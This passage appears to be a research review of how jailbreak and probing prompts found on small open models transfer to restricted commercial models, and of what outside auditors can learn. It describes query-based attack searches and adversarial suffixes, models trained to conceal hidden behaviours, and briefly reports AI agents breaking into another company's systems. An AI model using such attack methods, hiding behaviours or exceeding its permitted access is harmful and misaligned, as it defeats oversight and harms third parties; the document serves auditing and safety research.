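Each token's raw score is the dot product of the model's final internal state z and a fixed list of numbers u, so the log-odds equal z · (u_true − u_false). Two log-probabilities therefore give an outsider one exact measurement of the internal state, but the neighbour overlap that Angell and colleagues used requires the internal states of both models.

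### Agreement on answers and on evidence

The first score, prediction fidelity, is the squared correlation r² between two models' log-odds over many prompts. It is 1 if one model's log-odds are an exact linear function of the other's, and 0 if there is no linear relation. The second, attribution fidelity, is the r² between the effects of deleting parts of the prompt, where

effect of a sentence = log-odds with the sentence − log-odds without it

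Suppose two models read an invented three-sentence passage and answer the question "Can people visit the lighthouse in winter?"

| Deleted sentence | Model A: log-odds | Model A: effect | Model B: log-odds | Model B: effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 4.0 | | 4.1 | |
| "The lighthouse is open all year." | 0.5 | 3.5 | 3.6 | 0.5 |
| "Its café closes in November." | 4.2 | −0.2 | 4.5 | −0.4 |
| "It had more visitors last January than last July." | 3.7 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 3.2 |

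Both models answer "true" with almost the same confidence. But A's answer depends on the first sentence and B's on the third, and the r² between the two models' effects is only 0.02. Someone who used A to explain B would point to the wrong sentence.

Deleting one sentence at a time can also miss evidence. If a model could get the answer from either the first or the third sentence, deleting just one might change very little, and both would seem unimportant.

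### Eleven models on true-or-false questions

Chlenski and colleagues compared four Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, four Llama models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. One Llama model has 8 billion parameters and two have 70 billion. The researchers ran the larger Llama models through an API and treated them as closed. This left only five models whose internal states they could examine, the largest of which has 14 billion parameters.

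The main test used BoolQ, a set of 3,270 true-or-false questions about short passages. Across the 55 pairs of models, the median score was 0.718 for predictions, 0.451 for deleted sentences and 0.168 for deleted words. Repeated runs of the same model agreed far better than different models did, so random variation explains almost none of the disagreement between models.

Some of the 0.451 comes from deleting the question, which moves most models away from their original answer. When the researchers deleted only sentences from the passage, the median was 0.404. When they also shuffled one model's effects among sentences in the same position, keeping the correct answer and both models' answers the same, only 0.017 remained. The models' answers therefore depend to some extent on the same parts of the passage.

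The low score for single words may be the most relevant to prompt transfer, because searches such as ARCA change one token at a time. If two models respond so differently to losing a word, a word that helps trigger a behaviour in one may have no effect on the other. But these scores come from a reading exercise, and in a jailbreak one strong suffix can have a much larger effect than any word in these passages.

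The smallest Qwen model, with 0.5 billion parameters, agreed poorly with every other model, including the larger Qwens. It barely separated true statements from false ones, so it had few clear answers to compare with theirs. Very small Pythia models were also poor sources of prompts in tests by Melamed and colleagues.

Median agreement on answers was similar for pairs of models from the same family (0.710) and from different families (0.726). For deleted sentences, the median was slightly higher within families (0.489 against 0.439).

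### How much of the gap is real?

The prediction score is partly high because the questions have only two possible answers. Suppose two models have average log-odds of +5 when the correct answer is "true" and −5 when it is "false". Around those averages, their log-odds vary independently with a standard deviation of 2.5, and the two kinds of question are equally common. The models then have nothing in common beyond usually choosing the right answer. Yet the covariance is 25 and each variance is 25 + 6.25, which gives

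r² = (25 ÷ 31.25)² = 0.64

The effects of deleted sentences don't get this boost, because each one compares two log-odds for the same question and the model's overall lean towards "true" or "false" cancels. To see how much it mattered, Chlenski and colleagues recomputed both scores for each correct answer separately:

| Questions | Predictions | Deleted sentences |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
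| Correct answer "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Correct answer "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| "True", and both models right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| "False", and both models right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

The gap largely closes among questions that share the same correct answer, and it reverses among questions that both models answer correctly. However, keeping only the questions both models get right also narrows the range of the log-odds, which tends to lower their correlation.

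We therefore can't conclude that models generally agree more on answers than on evidence. Better support for "same answers, different reasons" comes from the questions that both models answered correctly, where the score for deleted sentences was still only 0.586.

Agreement on answers is still useful for choosing a surrogate, because ranking the 55 pairs by prediction score gives almost the same order as ranking them by the score for deleted sentences (rank correlation of 0.94).

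### Qwen 2.5 14B in place of GPT-4o

Prompts vary widely around these averages. Chlenski and colleagues looked more closely at GPT-4o and its best open surrogate, Qwen 2.5 14B. For each question, they measured how strongly Qwen's answer depended on a single sentence of the passage. In the third of prompts where this dependence was strongest, the sentence with the largest effect on Qwen also had the largest effect on GPT-4o 82% of the time. In the other two-thirds, this was true 47% of the time.

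In the top third of prompts, picking a sentence at random would have matched GPT-4o 29% of the time, and picking the sentence that shares the most words with the question would have matched it 63% of the time. Qwen did 19 points better than the word-matching method. It matched the other closed models at similar rates, between 76% and 86% in the top third. Two closed models agreed with each other about as often as Qwen agreed with a closed one.

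The method identifies the top third using only Qwen, so a researcher can tell in advance where the surrogate is likely to be reliable. Qwen's confidence in its answer did not help identify these prompts. A model can be very confident in an answer that doesn't depend on any single sentence.

Qwen answered "true" to more than 80% of the prompts in the top third. A passage often states a true answer in one sentence, but a false answer may depend on something the passage leaves out, which deleting sentences can't reveal.

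The surrogate was also least useful for explaining mistakes it did not share. When a closed model answered wrongly and Qwen answered correctly, the sentences that most influenced their answers matched only 40% to 49% of the time, even in the top third, compared with 66% to 80% when both gave the same wrong answer.

### Optimised system prompts

Chlenski and colleagues also tested prompt transfer. They used GEPA, an automatic method for improving prompts, to find a system prompt for each of the eleven models. The task was a difficult part of ANLI, a dataset in which a model must decide whether a statement follows from a text, contradicts it or does neither. They then tried every prompt on every model and recorded the changes in accuracy in an 11-by-11 table.

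Using a prompt on a model other than the one it came from lowered accuracy by 1.4% on average, or about six of the 400 test questions. Most of the effects were neutral or negative, and the effect of a transfer between two models could depend on which one the prompt came from. Lesort and colleagues had better results with chess puzzles, where most transferred prompts helped.

Single entries in the table are not very informative. On average, a transferred prompt changed a model's answer on about 38 of the 400 questions. If each change were equally likely to gain or lose a correct answer, accuracy could easily move up or down by three percentage points by chance. The average over all 110 transfers is more reliable, but it doesn't show whether model size matters, because the researchers did not separate small-to-large transfers from the others.

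In a related experiment, they gave all the models the same ten alternative system prompts and measured how much each prompt shifted the log-odds on every question. The average r² between two models' shifts was only 0.092. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gave very similar answers (the r² between their log-odds was 0.840), but a new system prompt did not shift them on the same questions (the r² between their shifts was 0.095).

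The figures for closed models are less certain because the APIs often left out one of the possible answers. In the ANLI tests, 13.5% to 51.0% of the scores were missing, depending on the model, and the researchers filled the gaps with a low value. Some of the measured shifts may come from answers dropping in and out of the API's list.

### Which APIs return log-probabilities?

The closed models in the study returned log-probabilities for only the 19 most likely tokens. If a model is almost certain of "true", the word "false" may not be among them. The researchers left out such cases on BoolQ, so the scores for closed models mostly come from questions on which those models were less certain. For pairs that included GPT-4.1, typically only 75% of the deletions had complete data.

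Chlenski and colleagues excluded Claude and GPT-5 because, they write, neither family gives users any log-probabilities. This is only partly correct for GPT-5. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users reported getting log-probabilities from GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4. But on all of these except GPT-5.1, asking for the two most likely tokens caused an error, and calculating log-odds requires the log-probabilities of both answers. A later post in the thread reports that GPT-5.4 had started to return the 20 most likely tokens, while GPT-5.4 mini still failed.

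Reasoning is the main obstacle to getting log-probabilities from OpenAI's models. A post in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* traces their absence in OpenAI's reasoning models to o1-preview. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove any request for log-probabilities unless they turn reasoning off. They can't turn it off in GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI describes as its most intelligent model, or in GPT-6.1 Sol. They can in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but a model may depend on different parts of a prompt when it answers without reasoning first.

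Without log-probabilities, an outsider could ask the model the same question many times and count how often each answer appears. This works poorly when one answer is much more likely than the other. At log-odds of 5, the less likely answer appears about once in 150 tries, so measuring how a deleted sentence changes the log-odds would take thousands of queries.

### Carrying tools between models

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, are much more optimistic about using one model to understand another. Interpretability research tries to explain models through their internal workings. One of its tools is the refusal direction, which Ball and colleagues used to study suffixes. Gupta and colleagues found that internal changes rarely transfer between independently developed models, because each model represents the same prompts with different numbers.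 Armstrong and colleagues correct for this difference with a learned map.

To make the map, they run both models on the same prompts and fit a linear formula that predicts the target's internal state y from the source's internal state x:

y ≈ xW + b

They then put a tool from the source through the map and use it on the target. The prompts need no labels. The researchers measure success as

recovery = (effect of the carried tool − no tool) ÷ (effect of the target's own tool − no tool)

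If a target refuses 2% of harmless requests normally, 82% after researchers add its own refusal direction, and 42% after they add a carried one, the recovery is (42 − 2) ÷ (82 − 2) = 50%.

They tested 11 open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Besides the refusal direction, they carried a direction that picks out correct answers and one that separates positive from negative film reviews. How well the tools worked depended strongly on the prompts they used to fit the map:

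| Tool | Map from ordinary questions | With prompts suited to the tool added |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal direction | 54% | 102% |
| Correct answers on ARC (science questions) | 16% | 88% |
| Correct answers on TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 77% | 98% |

On film reviews, the tool carried over with the better map was 89.6% accurate, about the same as the target model's own tool. Random directions of the same size recovered at most 1% of the refusal effect, so the size of the change alone does not explain the result. Adding just 16 harmful and 16 harmless requests to the ordinary questions was enough for the refusal direction.

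Model size had no clear effect on how well refusal directions transferred. A direction from a Llama with 1 billion parameters recovered 101% on one with 70 billion, and a direction from the larger model recovered 96% on the smaller one. But on ARC, larger sources transferred better, with a rank correlation of 0.68 between recovery and the ratio of source size to target size. The two smallest sources recovered between −25% and 89%, while every source with at least 2.6 billion parameters recovered 86% or more.

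The two smallest models may not have had a useful direction to transfer. On ARC, the 1-billion-parameter model's own direction was less accurate than its ordinary answers (34% against 37%), and the other model's direction added only four points. A better comparison would include only source models whose directions work on the models they came from.

### Do the two papers conflict?

Their results mostly fit together, although their titles suggest opposite conclusions. Armstrong and colleagues transfer averages between models, such as the averages over 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests used to compute the refusal direction. If the map's errors on different requests are independent, averaging over 128 requests shrinks them by a factor of about 11 (the square root of 128). The effect of deleting one sentence from one prompt isn't averaged, so its error isn't reduced in this way.

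Chlenski and colleagues similarly found that models agreed well on the broad difference between true and false statements, but less well on how statements differed within each group. Two models could therefore share a direction for "true" or "harmful" even if different words determine where a given prompt lies along it in each model.

The maps also leave much of the target's internal states unexplained, so the two models could give the same answers for different reasons. Armstrong and colleagues transferred their tools at points halfway or three quarters of the way through the models. A map built from ordinary questions explained only 47% of the variation in the target's internal states at the halfway point and 38% at the three-quarter point. At the final layer, which determines the log-odds, it explained 34%.

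The papers disagree on how far to generalise. Armstrong and colleagues treat a tool from one model as an estimate of a mechanism that other models share, while Chlenski and colleagues want researchers to check each explanation on the target. The positive results cover only three simple tools, so they don't show that more detailed explanations would also carry over. Both studies include Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, so researchers could test this directly by deleting a sentence, putting the resulting change in Qwen's internal state through the map, and checking whether the result predicts the change in Llama's answer.

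The map also requires the target's internal states, so people outside the company can't fit one for a model they can reach only through an API. They can at most compare answers and, where log-probabilities are available, the effects of changing the prompt.

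## What a test on a small model tells an auditor of a restricted one

Suppose an auditor has prompts that make a small open model misbehave and wants to know what they imply about a commercial model. Published transfer rates run from almost nothing to nearly 90%:

| Experiment | Source → target | Size ratio | What counted as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | GPT-2 → GPT-3 | about 230, if GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters | toxic output | 21% |
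| Melamed and colleagues | Vicuna-7B → Vicuna-13B | 1.9 | top rating for answering the original prompt | 64% |
| Zou and colleagues | Vicuna and Guanaco → GPT-4 | unknown | no refusal, one suffix | 29% |
| Meade and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat → Llama-2-13B-Chat | 1.9 | harmful responses beyond the base rate | near zero |
| Transluce | gpt-oss-20b → GPT-4.1 | unknown | success on 48 tasks | 88% |
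| Transluce | gpt-oss-20b → Claude Sonnet 4 | unknown | success on 48 tasks | 26% |
| Wu and colleagues | Qwen2.5 14B → Qwen2.5 32B | 2.3 | harmful answer | 56.5% |
| Mitra | Gemma 3 12B → Gemma 4 31B | 2.6 | harmful answer | 2.4% |
| Rajeev and colleagues | DeepSeek V3 → R1 | 1 | wrong answer to a maths problem | 20% |

These rates are not comparable enough to rank. The 64% includes prompts that failed on the source model, while the 21% covers only prompts that worked on it. Meade and colleagues subtracted the base rate, and the others did not. The judges also differ, and even a shared judge would not make a rate for wrong sums comparable with a rate for insults. The safest comparisons are within one experiment, such as between the 88% and 26% that Transluce got with a single investigator.

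### Did the prompt fail, or did the target resist?

When prompts found on the small model fail on the restricted one, the auditor can't tell from the failures alone whether the restricted model resists every prompt of that kind or whether these prompts fail only because they suit the small model. In the second case, someone else may still find prompts that work on the restricted model.

An auditor has to search for attacks on each model directly to learn how common real resistance is. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* reports such searches on Pythia models from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. The models were first turned into classifiers, for example to recognise spam, and the search looked for suffixes that would make each one change a correct answer. On film reviews, the search succeeded almost every time on the smallest model and less than 20% of the time on the largest.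 On spam, it succeeded more often on a model with 6.7 billion parameters than on one with 124 million, and on a task about word length, size made no difference.

Safety training made the pattern clearer. Among Qwen2.5 chat models, which had received it, the larger ones consistently resisted suffixes better. The researchers also trained the classifiers on attacked examples, and five rounds of this cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20% on several tasks. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of resistance, although each round took more compute.

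Chance also has a large effect on robustness. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, an earlier FAR.AI study of Pythia, compared checkpoints of the same model from the last 3% of pretraining. Their robustness varied so much that the choice of checkpoint could matter more than doubling the model's size, and sometimes more than increasing it tenfold.

In *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation*, Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues (2024) tried to make models write exact harmful strings. Vicuna became harder to break as it grew from 7 to 33 billion parameters. But the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 was harder to break than the largest Vicuna, so safety training probably mattered more than size.

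A large commercial model could therefore be resistant, especially if its developer has trained it against similar prompts. But resistance depends on how hard someone searches for a prompt that works. In *Scaling Trends*, the success rate rose smoothly with the compute spent on the attack, even when the models had been trained against it. If the defender doubled the compute for this training, the attacker could keep the success rate at 2% with less than double the compute. The attacker's advantage shrank as the models grew, so it might disappear for much larger ones.

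A model that resists one kind of attack can also remain vulnerable to others. Large classifiers trained against suffixes resisted strings near the end of the text almost as well as they resisted suffixes, but no model reliably resisted strings at the beginning. An auditor who tries only suffixes can't conclude much about other prompts.

### What ten failures are worth

How much a failed test should reassure an auditor depends on whether the failures are independent. Say that a target "has the behaviour" if a good search on the target itself would find prompts that produce it. If p is the probability of this before the test, and F is the chance that all the transferred prompts fail on a target that has the behaviour, then after they all fail

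P(target has the behaviour) = pF ÷ (pF + 1 − p)

Take the 21% that Jones and colleagues measured, and imagine two worlds in which it is the average transfer rate for targets that have the behaviour. In the uniform world, every prompt has a 21% chance on every such target, independently. In the divided world, half of these targets resist every prompt from the source, and on the rest each prompt has a 42% chance. An auditor who starts from even odds and tries ten prompts gets these results:

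| | Uniform world | Divided world |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one of ten works | 1 − 0.79¹⁰ = 90.5% | 0.5 × (1 − 0.58¹⁰) = 49.8% |
| Probability of the behaviour after ten failures | 8.6% | 33.4% |
| After 20 failures | 0.9% | 33.3% |

Ten failures are thus fairly reassuring in the uniform world but not in the divided one. In the divided world, if the target has the behaviour despite ten failures, it almost certainly belongs to the resistant half, where an eleventh prompt will fail too, so more prompts from the same source hardly help.

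The evidence suggests that transfer rates vary widely between target models. Xiao and colleagues found that suffixes from Llama-2-7B-Chat succeeded 79% of the time on Mistral-7B and 5.8% on Gemma-7B. An auditor who knew only the average of the two, 42%, would expect ten independent attempts to all fail 0.4% of the time. On Gemma-7B, they would all fail 55% of the time (0.942¹⁰).

Prompts from other sources can help. If a target that resists one source had an independent 50% chance of resisting the next, a long run of failures from two sources would leave a 20% probability that the target has the behaviour, and from three sources 11%. But assuming independence is optimistic. Llama-2-7B-Chat resisted suffixes from almost every source that Meade and colleagues tried, yet Yang and colleagues jailbroke it on half of their requests by searching for prompts directly on that model.

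A success on the target is much more informative, if it is real. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless responses. Ten prompts would produce at least one false alarm on 18% of targets that don't have the behaviour (1 − 0.98¹⁰). In the divided world, one or more flagged responses would raise the probability only from 50% to 76%. If a person reads the response and the prompt works again on a second try, little doubt remains.

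A confirmed success is therefore strong evidence about the target, while finding nothing is weak evidence. However, a success shows only that the behaviour is possible, not how often ordinary users would see it or whether the search on the small model was needed to find it.

### How to run the test

An auditor can make the test more informative by searching for prompts on several open models from different developers. A model fine-tuned on the same data as the target is especially worth including, because prompts that trigger overlong answers transferred well between models trained on R1's output. The auditor should keep only prompts that work repeatedly on the model where they were found, then send them to the target unchanged. The auditor should also fix the definition of success, the decoding settings and the number of tries in advance.

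The auditor should include two controls in the same test. Plain requests and random strings of similar length give the base rate, and a search on the target through its API estimates the rate for prompts found directly on it. This search may be too weak to find anything, so the auditor should also run it on an open model that other methods are known to break.

Here is an invented audit of a commercial model, with 50 trials in each row and 95% Wilson intervals:

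| Prompts | Successes on the target | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| From open model A | 14 | 17% to 42% |
| From open model B | 3 | 2% to 16% |
| From open model C | 0 | 0% to 7% |
| Plain requests | 2 | 1% to 13% |
| Search through the target's API | 20 | 28% to 54% |

The prompts from model A clearly transferred. Those from model B did no better than plain requests, within the margin of error. If the auditor had used only model C, the target would have looked safe, but the search through the API shows that it was vulnerable and that model C was a poor source of prompts.

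Combining the three sources would give 17 successes in 150, or 11%, with an interval from 7% to 17%. That interval is misleadingly precise because it treats the 150 prompts as independent, although their success depends mostly on which model they came from. The success rate for a fourth source could easily fall outside it. It is better to report each source separately, along with the prompts that failed.

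Even a long run of failures leaves some uncertainty about the rate for a single source. With no successes in n trials, the upper end of the Wilson interval is

3.84 ÷ (n + 3.84)

which is 28% for ten prompts and 3.7% for a hundred. This limit applies only to prompts of the same kind from the same source.

### Searching through the target's API

A small model can still help an auditor who can send the target many prompts. Hayase and colleagues searched for prompts using the target's own responses, rather than relying on transfer alone. They used a small open model to narrow down the candidates and the target's log-probabilities to choose which ones to keep. The objective was demanding because the target had to write a given harmful string exactly.

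| Method | Small model | Target | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer only | Vicuna 7B | Vicuna 13B | 0% |
| Transfer only | Vicuna 13B | Vicuna 7B | 0% |
| Search with queries to the target | Vicuna 13B | Vicuna 7B | 38.8% |
| Search with queries to the target | Vicuna 7B | Vicuna 7B | 79.1% |

The 0% rates are consistent with the wide transfer that Zou and colleagues reported, since their prompts only had to stop the target from refusing. But a transfer test can miss a lot, because the search with queries succeeded on more than a third of the strings using the same small model and the same 7-billion-parameter target as the failed transfer.

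On a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the search succeeded on 79.6% of the 574 strings for at most ten cents each, and on 86.0% for at most twenty. The starting prompts alone worked for about 28%, so searching with the twenty-cent limit added roughly 58 percentage points. The small model was Mistral 7B, which had no safety training. Hayase and colleagues considered it unsuitable as a source for pure transfer, but it was good enough to suggest candidates.

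They also tested how the choice of small model affected this kind of search within the Vicuna family. The 7B model was a poor guide to the larger models, and the 13B model was a poor guide to the 7B one. But when the target was the 33B model, searching with the 13B model worked almost as well as searching with the 33B model itself. They suggest that the two larger models resemble each other more than either resembles the smallest. This gives an auditor another reason not to rely on the smallest open model.

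The method has become harder to use since 2024, because it depends on log-probabilities that many commercial models no longer return. But an auditor can instead let another language model question the target and learn from its written answers. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues tested this in *AuditBench* (2026) on 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and not to admit it. An investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 examined each version 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses at the end of each run.

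With ordinary chat alone, the investigator identified the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used another model to write many varied openings, which the target continued as plain text, outside the chat format. When the investigator wrote the openings itself, plain-text continuation did no better than chat. Auditors can use this tool only if the developer's interface allows text outside the chat format.

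These results also show how strongly a failed search suggests that a behaviour is absent. One set of models had learned to criticise laws that regulate AI. On one of these models, the investigator found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 15 of 16 with the best tool. From a starting probability of 50%, one failed run with chat alone would lower the probability of the behaviour only to 48%, while one with the best tool would lower it to 6%.

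An auditor of a real model can't know these detection rates in advance, and they vary widely with training. On the versions hardest to audit, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. All 56 models share a single base model and their behaviours are artificial, so the rates may be quite different for flaws that arise by accident.

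A search through the API is therefore the better test when the auditor can make enough queries. Transferred prompts are still useful because testing them takes few queries, and they could serve as starting points for the search. They may also reveal failures the auditor would not think to look for.

### What deeper access adds

Access to the target's parameters would let an auditor run a gradient search on the target and measure the direct rate properly. The gap between transfer and direct search on Llama-2-7B suggests how much more effective this could be than transfer. For other kinds of audit, more queries may help more than deeper access.

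In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small networks to carry out simulated audits. They measured how well the networks performed with more access to the target, more queries to it or more parameters of their own.

One task was to estimate the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups of people. More queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the auditing network was reasonably large, while access to the classifier's internal states reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a property of the outputs.

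Detecting lies by language models was different. The researchers used four open models with 24 to 72 billion parameters and measured success by AUROC:

| What the auditor had | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 3,000 transcripts, no internal states | 0.90 |
| 100 transcripts, one internal layer | 0.92 |
| 3,000 transcripts, one internal layer | 0.98 |

Access to one layer helped more than 2,900 extra transcripts did, but further layers added 0.01 or less on average. A developer could therefore give an auditor most of the benefit by sharing one layer instead of the whole model.

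However, the detectors learned from labelled examples of one kind of lie. With full access and the most data, their average AUROC was 0.99 on that kind and 0.67 on others. More access and more data sometimes worsened results on the other kinds, probably because the detectors fitted the original kind too closely.

Sheshadri and colleagues found less benefit from internal access. Tools that read or changed internal states raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it on models trained more strongly not to confess. The two results are compatible because Goyal and colleagues told their detectors what to look for, whereas the investigator had to work out what was wrong and often failed to turn a useful clue into the right guess.

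Neither study measured how much gradients help in a search for rare prompts, the question most relevant here. One could test this on an open model by giving one team only API access and another the parameters, with both teams given the same compute and the same behaviours to find.

### What auditors can see in late 2026

Most outsiders can still only send prompts to commercial models and read the answers, but a few organisations now have more access. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company has started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, and METR will publish its risk assessments.

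OpenAI followed in November 2026. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The arrangements are temporary, and each covers a limited subject. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine their developers' control. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

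METR's access comes closest to what a prompt search needs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes terms that let METR sample from saved versions of a model in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and design its own experiments to elicit misbehaviour. METR could therefore try prompts found on a small model on the restricted model itself, without product filters affecting the result. It could also run a gradient search if its access lets it compute gradients.

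Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. Critics in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) object to its narrow scope, the lists of pre-approved staff and the lack of access to internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

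If an evaluator's report mentions no prompts that triggered the behaviour, there may have been none, or the developer may have removed them. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes a contract that can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. OpenAI told Reuters that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions, which would at least let readers know that something is missing.

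These arrangements are voluntary. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act gives the European Commission the legal power to evaluate general-purpose models or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. That access could allow evaluators both to confirm results on the target model and to search it directly, but Article 92 doesn't give independent researchers a right to do either.

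### When outsiders can test only a sibling

Developers sometimes keep their most capable model, or a version with fewer safeguards, for internal use or a few selected customers. Outsiders may then have access only to a smaller model or one with more safeguards. They can use it to search for prompts that trigger a behaviour, but they can't check whether those prompts work on the restricted model.

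Auditors can be barred from querying a model even when they are investigating a serious incident. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues note that the researchers could not query the main model involved, had to keep to seven agreed questions and had to let OpenAI redact non-public information.

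How much an auditor can learn from testing a public sibling of the restricted model depends on how the two differ. If the public version is the same model with extra training to refuse, a prompt that gets past this training will probably also work on the restricted version. A failure on the public version is weak evidence that the prompt would fail on the restricted one, because the extra training may be the only cause. If the sibling is smaller, a prompt may fail only because the sibling couldn't follow it, or succeed because of a weakness that the larger model lacks.

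An auditor could estimate the risk from pairs of sibling models that are both public. If prompts transferred in seven out of ten such pairs, the Wilson interval for the true share would run from 40% to 89%. The withheld model also may not resemble the others, because developers tend to withhold a model that is more capable or more dangerous than its siblings, and either difference could affect transfer. In the Pythia results, even two versions from the same training run could differ substantially in robustness.

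Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that external tests can come too late to prevent some of the worst failures. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release, but these failures may happen earlier, while the company is using the model internally.

As a modest remedy, the developer could run the auditor's prompts on the withheld model and return the answers, but the auditor would have to trust that they are genuine. In another simulation by Goyal and colleagues, developers of small classifiers sometimes reported the response to a different input. An auditing network given only the reported yes-or-no prediction did no better than chance at detecting this (AUROC 0.50), however many queries it had. A false answer in full sentences would be harder to fake convincingly, because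 it has to fit the prompt, but a developer could still replace a harmful answer with a plausible refusal. An auditor on site could avoid the problem by entering the prompts and reading the responses directly.
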